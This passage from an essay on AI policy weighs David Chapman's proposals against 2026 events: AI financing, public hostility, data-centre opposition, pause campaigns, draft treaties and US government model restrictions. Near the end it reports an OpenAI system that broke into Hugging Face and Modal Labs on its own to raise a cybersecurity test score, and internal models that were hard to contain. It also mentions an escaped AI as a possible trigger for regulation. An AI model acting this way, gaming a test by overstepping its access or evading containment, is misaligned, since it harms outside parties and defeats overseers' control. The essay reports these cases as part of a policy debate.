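2. The companies' main motive may be to create a good corporate image that offsets the obvious harm they do.
3. Bad publicity for AI would remove that benefit.
4. The companies would then have no incentive to fund the research, and funding would fall.

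The claim about advertising was more plausible when Google and Meta dominated industrial AI research. The biggest spenders are now more varied. In *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*, Faisal (2026) lists the "hyperscalers", the largest cloud companies, as Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX. Of these, only Meta and Alphabet, which owns Google, get most of their revenue from advertising.

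Much of the money is also borrowed. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) projected that outside finance, mostly debt, would cover about half of planned AI spending. By November 2026, the Bank estimated that hyperscalers would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds that year, more than double the previous year's total and about 8% of all bond issuance by investment-grade companies. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) adds that the industry, including chipmakers and data-centre operators, is borrowing more than the British government.

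These figures cover data centre construction as well as research, so they don't show who pays researchers' salaries. Advertising matters more than the bond figures suggest, because its large profits make investors more willing to lend to Alphabet and Meta. Still, even if a campaign persuaded every advertising executive, Microsoft, Amazon and many bondholders would have their own reasons to continue.

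Corporate image is also a weak explanation for spending on this scale. A company that only wanted to look benevolent could do so far more cheaply and without taking on debt. Salon (2026) published a more convincing explanation. Once a technology company has saturated its market, it stops growing and its shares fall to a fraction of their old price. Executives who hold those shares therefore have good reason to promise a new source of growth, whether or not the public likes it.

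The economist Krugman goes further in *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?*, arguing that AI companies chose a menacing image. He says they predicted huge job losses partly to impress Wall Street and partly to frighten other businesses into buying AI before their competitors did. If he is right, some of the bad publicity that Chapman wants helped the companies raise money. But Krugman's main examples are Anthropic and OpenAI, and advertising companies may have had other motives. Chapman says only that image *may* be their main motive.

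### Public hostility in 2026

Chapman's measure has come close to being tested, because AI has become very unpopular in the United States, though he had little to do with it. Ojha's *AI has a PR problem* reports a March 2026 NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, in which 26% had a positive view of AI and 46% a negative one. The margin of error is about three points, too small to explain the gap. AI's net rating was slightly worse than that of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency.

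Other polls had similar results. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here*, published in May, gives no sample sizes but cites a recent Gallup survey in which 18% of people aged 14 to 29 said they felt hopeful about AI. In an Economist/YouGov poll that month, more than 70% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, including 68% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats. The share with negative views of AI in YouGov's polling had risen from 34% to just over 50% in three years. But hostility on this scale may be mainly American. In international data from Stanford, the share of people who expected AI to do more good than harm rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025.

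So AI can no longer do much for a company's reputation, at least in the United States. On Chapman's theory, funding should have started to fall, but hyperscalers' AI-related borrowing more than doubled in the same year, and the Bank of England expects the industry to need even more finance in 2027. One year is a short test of the theory, and spending might have grown faster if people had liked AI. Some executives had also barely noticed the backlash, so it couldn't have changed their incentives. When Axios asked the head of Superhuman Mail, which sells an AI email assistant, about it, he said, "We don't really see that." But it is hard to see how a campaign could make Americans much more hostile to AI than they already are.

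Adoption has been just as resilient. In September 2025, Willison (2025) quoted the technologist Anil Dash, who agreed with the substance of nearly every common criticism of AI but said that competing to express it in the most scathing way had "done zero to slow down adoption". Companies caused some of that adoption by bundling AI into products people already had, but AI apps were also near the top of almost every app store because individuals chose to download them.

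Dash was talking about users, whereas Chapman's measure targets funders. The objection still applies, because the more a company earns from customers, the less it needs a reputation for public spirit. An advertising company that funds AI to improve its image might stop when the funding makes it look bad, but a company with millions of paying subscribers would not.

Amodei, the head of Anthropic, disputes that warnings about AI caused the hostility. In remarks that Willison (2026) quoted in August, he called it a decades-old crisis of trust, in which ordinary people suspect companies, governments and the technology industry of finding new ways to cheat them. Amodei has an interest in this explanation, since critics blame his warnings. But polling that Krugman cites partly supports him. In 2015, 71% of Americans told the Pew Research Center that technology companies had a positive effect on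 the country. By 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, that goodwill had gone.

If Amodei is right, publicity against AI adds little to existing distrust, and campaigners can't take much credit for the polls. His explanation also undermines the idea that companies can improve their image through AI research. He says most people now find the promise that AI will cure cancer deceptive, and that "actually curing cancer" will win back trust. The journalist Nilay Patel, a much harsher critic of the industry, similarly said in November that it will stay unpopular until it makes better products (quoted in Willison, 2026). On both accounts, the bad image would fade if AI became obviously useful, however well Chapman's supporters campaigned.

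*How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public* describes a large study in which a British group tested messages designed to alarm people about AI. The claim that AI will cause human extinction largely failed, while warnings about AI-enabled warfare and environmental damage worked better. That is encouraging for Chapman, who writes about disasters short of extinction. But the article objects to the method of searching for whichever message will turn people against AI. This objection is especially strong against Chapman, because he accuses AI researchers of misleading talk and warns against ideologies that spread by provoking people. He would need a campaign that stuck to documented harms even when a less accurate message polled better.

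### Opposition to data centres

Local campaigners have had more visible success than critics of AI's image. Stan (2026) reports in *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion* that campaigners blocked or delayed about as many projects in the first quarter of 2026 as in all of 2025. The number of opposition groups had doubled to 833, across 49 states. The research service Heatmap Pro also counted a record number of outright cancellations that quarter.

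In the second quarter, local opponents blocked or delayed another 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Johnson's *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (2026) reports that cancellations doubled to 16 projects in the third quarter, and McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) puts the halted investment at $64 billion. Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026), based on a survey of public records and financial information, gives a much higher total for the year by early October.

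The totals differ partly because some include delays while others count only cancellations. They also overstate the loss to the industry, since a delayed project may go ahead later and a developer may build a cancelled one in another county. Even so, Morgan Stanley's analysts said public pushback was "emerging as a binding constraint", particularly on data centres.

Local opposition to data centres works differently from Chapman's measure. Data centres take up land, use large amounts of electricity and water, and can pollute the air when they generate their own power. A resident can object to all of that and still use ChatGPT every day. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that Krugman cites, 57% of Americans said they would oppose a data centre in their neighbourhood and 14% said they would support one. Opponents don't need to change a company's motives, because a council can stop the building by refusing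 permission. AI's bad reputation may help them recruit, but nobody has measured how much.

Local opposition could also affect funding, through its effect on investors rather than on corporate image. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies wrote that data-centre setbacks were "sapping confidence" among investors. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) attributes recent swings in asset prices to uncertainty about the pace of data-centre development and doubt about how much AI investment will turn into earnings. The Bank doesn't say how much of the uncertainty about pace comes from local opposition. But it estimates that hyperscalers' debts and other commitments exceed $4 trillion, and warns that these could come under strain if investors lower their expectations of AI revenue. A campaigner who wanted to reduce funding would therefore do better to persuade lenders that AI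 will be unprofitable than to persuade the public that it is immoral.

Blocking data centres is a blunt way to get the result Chapman wants. It restricts computing power for everyone, including people who build the narrow medical systems he favours or study how text generators work, and a company short of computing power can still prioritise its most powerful model. Officials have nevertheless begun restricting data centres before developers propose them. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) lists a statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centres in New York and a temporary pause on standalone ones in Cleveland, which give officials time to write rules on land, water and electricity.

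## Pausing, regulation and the AI companies

Chapman's mildest demand is that everyone involved in AI use "enormously greater caution". He also wants governments to regulate neural networks and engineers to replace them with better alternatives, because he considers them "not inevitable". His strongest demand is that people shut down existing AI systems instead of hoping that someone will find a way to make them safe.

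A company could claim to have met the first demand by hiring more testers and delaying a launch, and outsiders would struggle to show otherwise. Regulation is easier to check. A regulator who enforced the engineering norms that Chapman favours might require a developer to show how reliable a system is before selling it. If neural networks are unreliable and can't be fixed, as Chapman believes, none could pass such a test for a high-stakes job, and the regulation would in effect ban them from it.

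The demand for a shutdown seems to conflict with another of Chapman's claims. In the chapter "Who is in control of AI?", as Arnold summarises it, Chapman warns that people may have missed their chance to switch off the AI that already threatens civilisation. For recommender systems, the obstacle can't be technical, because their owners control the computers they run on. In 2020, researchers replaced ranked feeds with chronological ones for some Facebook and Instagram users. Judging by the chapter's title, Chapman may doubt that anyone has both the power and the motive to switch these systems off. His remark is more literally true of text generators that companies have published for anyone to download, because nobody can recall the copies.

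On this reading, Chapman can demand a shutdown and doubt that it will happen without contradicting himself. His near-term measures don't depend on a shutdown, since a law against web tracking would weaken recommenders even if they kept running.

### Chapman and the 2023 pause letter

In March 2023, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and hundreds of others signed an open letter about AI. They asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. If the laboratories refused, the signatories wanted governments to "step in and institute a moratorium". An article in Reason opposed a pause on the grounds that people advance through trial and error and will do the same with AI.

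Chapman took no side in his known comment on the debate. On 30 March, Chapman (2023) recommended a survey of the competing positions by the writer Jon Stokes and wrote, "Nobody knows what to think about AI now". His view of the letter and the campaigns that followed it can therefore only be inferred. He would probably welcome a halt, since he wants something more drastic, but consider six months far too short and the range of systems far too narrow. There is no sign that he has softened since. In March 2026, his website still described his book as explaining "what you can do to stop it".

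### How pause campaigners differ from him

PauseAI has changed the wording of its demand several times. In October 2024, PauseAI (2024) wanted to stop the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. Four months later, PauseAI (2025) asked for a temporary pause on "the most powerful general AI systems", which no longer tied the demand to an ageing product. By 2026, according to *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, the group wanted a pause on advanced general-purpose AI development, ultimately under a binding international treaty.

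The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the danger of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), has drafted an example of such a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would limit the scale of AI training, track the specialised chips that training requires, and restrict dangerous research.

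| | Chapman | PauseAI | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger feared | Social collapse, which existing systems could cause | Superintelligent systems that people can't control | Extinction, misuse and instability between states, all from superintelligence |
| Systems covered | Existing and future AI, including recommenders but not narrow AI | New, advanced general-purpose models | Large-scale training and dangerous research |
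| Condition for resuming | Someone finds a specific path with a minimal chance of catastrophe | People know how to build the systems safely and keep them under democratic control | Development can proceed without the dangers |
| Enforcement | Public pressure, professional refusal and law | National pauses, then a binding treaty | An international agreement with verification |

The proposals are most alike in their conditions for resuming, though PauseAI's also requires democratic control. A safe system could still fail PauseAI's condition if one company alone decided how to use it.

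Chapman and MIRI differ most about the danger. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft treaty starts from the claim that if anyone builds a superhuman AI using present methods, the most likely outcome is catastrophe. Chapman calls it "futile" to ask when such an AI will arrive, because nobody has coherently described what "it" is. He also thinks that all three words in "artificial general intelligence" mislead people about the risks. The treaty partly avoids the problem of definition by limiting the scale of training, which inspectors can measure without agreeing on what superintelligence is.

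Even if every company obeyed a government ban on training more powerful models, social media recommenders could keep showing people more of what made them angry last week. Companies could also keep adjusting the software to each day's clicks, as long as they stayed under the limit on training. The ban might stop them from later using a much more powerful model to run the feed, which would help. But Chapman says current AI is potentially apocalyptic "even without further technology development", so the ban would leave his main concern in place. The draft treaty would explicitly let people keep access to current, safe AI applications, and the parties would have to decide whether a recommender counts as safe.

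Abolishing recommenders would also do little to slow the development of superintelligence, so addressing both dangers requires both kinds of measure.

Some campaigners propose a route that would serve both. *What are ways to prevent development of dangerous AI?* suggests a digital surveillance ban, which would forbid machines from taking data from people, or from the spaces they are in, without their "free express consent". This is broader than a ban on tracking people for advertising. If it covered what people write online, developers would need the writers' permission to train a general model on text from across the internet. The same campaigners want to forbid any machine from learning more than one job, which is close to Chapman's exception for narrow AI. They also suggest funding lawsuits by privacy advocates and artists, who can go to court without waiting for a treaty.

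Chapman also wants researchers to find a replacement for neural networks, which could undermine a treaty. If they found one that needed far fewer chips, a small group could build a powerful system while staying well below a limit on training, and inspectors who counted chips would miss it.

### The companies' strategy

The leading companies build increasingly powerful models and try to make each one safe enough to use. Amodei would continue development, and he thinks the most constructive course is to "advocate for limited rules" while people learn whether the evidence supports stronger ones. Chapman would stop until somebody finds a safe path. Amodei's approach works well for harms that appear gradually and can be repaired, but badly if the first clear evidence is a disaster.

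The companies became more open to slowing down during 2026. On 4 June, Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, which warned that AI systems might be able to design and train their own successors within two years. The company called on the major laboratories to slow down or temporarily pause the development of their most advanced models. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially to sell shares to the public only days earlier, at a valuation close to $1 trillion. A company near the front of the field has something to gain from a pause that stops its rivals from advancing. The warning may still be true, but this is a reason to ask whether Anthropic would accept a pause that made it lose its lead.

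Then an OpenAI system broke into two other technology companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying on its own to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He later said developers might have to "pace the rate of AI development" so that society had time to prepare.

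In late July, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a statement titled *Pacing the Frontier*. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). It leaves open when to use them. Some signatories went further, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, who compared the coming acceleration to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" and said that survival depended on coordinating to slow down.

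In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the commentator Zvi explains why someone might want the option of a slowdown without using it. Until the Hugging Face incident, he would have opposed forcing the laboratories to slow down, because the available tools were poor and it was too early. He would have preferred them to move more staff and money into safety work, which he thinks they badly neglect.

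OpenAI has already pledged to pause development if a model reaches the "critical" tier of its safety policy, until it can build better controls. Several outside experts thought the Hugging Face incident might have crossed that threshold, but OpenAI had not confirmed this when Fortune (2026) reported on it. OpenAI has since rated both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability, and the AI Security Institute said in December that its tests supported the rating. GPT-6.2 Astra is nevertheless on the market, presumably because OpenAI judged that its controls had become good enough. It may have been right, but OpenAI is under pressure to release its models and also decides whether they are dangerous and whether the safeguards are adequate.

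Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be safely released. Both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others say training should stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

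OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it may slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The Hugging Face incident supports this last point, because the system did its damage during a test rather than in use by a customer.

These reports support Chapman's doubt that the builders know how to make their systems safe. They are also evidence that the companies' strategy can catch some problems, since staff found the dangerous behaviour in tests and are arguing about it before release. Chapman would object that the models already exist. If a company trains a model before finding out how dangerous it is, the company has already taken the risk he wants people to avoid.

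### Why each company keeps going

A company or state that stops alone gives up money and influence while its rivals continue. Each may therefore prefer to continue even if everyone would be better off stopping together, which is why Axios compared the laboratories' position to a prisoner's dilemma. A reader of an early excerpt from Chapman's book raised this objection, saying that racing is individually rational if AI will have a massive impact. Another reader asked how racing could be rational if AI is very likely to kill you.

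Whether a company would stop depends on how much its decision changes the risk. Suppose it puts the chance of catastrophe at 60% if everybody races and 55% if it alone drops out. Dropping out would lower the risk by five percentage points, but the company would give up whatever it would have gained if things had gone well. Executives who cared mostly about winning might keep going, while those who gave full weight to everyone else's lives would still stop, because five points is an enormous difference when billions of people could die.

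Many executives probably don't accept those numbers. According to The Spectator, Silicon Valley's leaders probably think that only they can work out how to control superintelligence, and that somebody else will build it if they don't. A company that believes this expects the risk to rise if it drops out, perhaps from 60% to 65%, so it can see racing as a public service. Its rivals can all believe the same about themselves, although they can't all be the safest. The second reader's question is a good argument for companies agreeing to stop together, but it won't persuade a company with these beliefs to stop alone.

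Todd, in *What would actually reduce AI risk*, says that a pause won't be practical without some way to detect cheating, and that it would need to include China. He thinks that even a slowdown that caused a small delay could reduce the risks significantly, and that it would have a much better chance politically than a pause. He thinks it would be better still to spread an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI rapidly improves AI, over ten years instead of the 3 to 12 months it might otherwise take.

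Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, points to past arms control agreements and proposes an international body to monitor AI development. He concedes that inspectors would struggle to distinguish benign from dangerous work. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* argues that a pause would fail because it is difficult to verify what the most advanced systems can do. But inspectors don't need to measure a system's abilities directly if they can find the chips and check how companies use them. Large data centres are hard to hide, so this could work as long as powerful models need them.

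Enforcement is harder still. Nate Soares of MIRI told The Spectator that states should back a treaty with military force and, as a last resort, be prepared to bomb data centres, even in a rogue state with nuclear weapons, because he thinks the alternative is death. Someone who puts the chance of extinction much lower could reasonably fear the bombing more than the AI. Other critics say any world authority strong enough to enforce a pause would raise the risk of a permanent global tyranny. Chapman can avoid both problems as long as he asks only for national laws and public pressure, but a worldwide shutdown would raise them again.

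Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. Todd expects it to grow as AI becomes more powerful, and he thinks a sudden event such as an escaped AI could push governments to act. PauseAI is preparing for such a moment because it thinks a movement has to exist before the opportunity comes. The Hugging Face incident, a small test of this idea, led to a large petition within the industry, but the petitioners asked for tools rather than a halt.

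### Measures that need no treaty

Chapman's near-term measures mostly avoid the collective-action problem, because much of the benefit goes to whoever adopts them. A hospital that fixes its software is harder to hack, whatever other hospitals do. A country that bans web tracking protects its own residents even if its neighbours don't follow, and making social media feeds calmer may also calm that country's politics.

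Companies still face a version of the problem within each country. If one social network makes its feed less provocative, its users may move to a rival. A government can solve this by imposing the same rule on every network operating in its country, which is far easier than getting the United States and China to trust each other. Some advertising money might move abroad, but no government would have to fear that a rival country was secretly building a better recommender to use against it.

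If the United States alone shut down general-purpose AI, it would stop many of the leading developers and probably delay the most dangerous systems. But it would also give up the benefits of general-purpose models while remaining exposed to those built elsewhere. PauseAI wants individual countries, especially the United States, to pause at once, but doesn't expect any of them to risk its competitive advantage for long unless others do the same. Bad publicity has a similar limit, because an American campaign puts little pressure on a Chinese company with Chinese customers.

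### What the US government imposed in 2026

In June 2026, President Trump issued an executive order for a "voluntary framework" that would give the US government access to top AI models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) treats the result as a licensing system in practice.

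The Commerce Department's action shows that a government can take a leading model off the market quickly, without a treaty. Those 19 days are evidence against the claim that nobody can stop a large AI company. But the episode also shows the weakness of acting against one company. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Anthropic could comply only by disabling the models for everyone, and the vulnerability behind the order was already reproducible in rival systems. The institute concludes that governments should control the most dangerous uses of AI instead of trying to stop AI.

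The government's action was also much narrower than a pause. It took models away from customers, whereas PauseAI and MIRI want to prevent companies from training more powerful ones. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November 2026) reported that officials would not disclose details of the new testing system, so the public can't tell what a model has to do to fail or whether officials treat every company alike.

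Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want to go much further, and have introduced a bill for a moratorium on building data centres. Leicht, in *Press Play To Continue*, calls pausing AI "bad policy and worse politics" and says a ban on construction would crash the AI market and pause the progress it drives. The bill would come closer to what pause campaigners want than anything the government has imposed. It would do less about recommenders, which already run in existing data centres. The voluntary framework doesn't cover recommenders, because it deals with top models before release, and a company can change how it ranks posts without releasing a new model.
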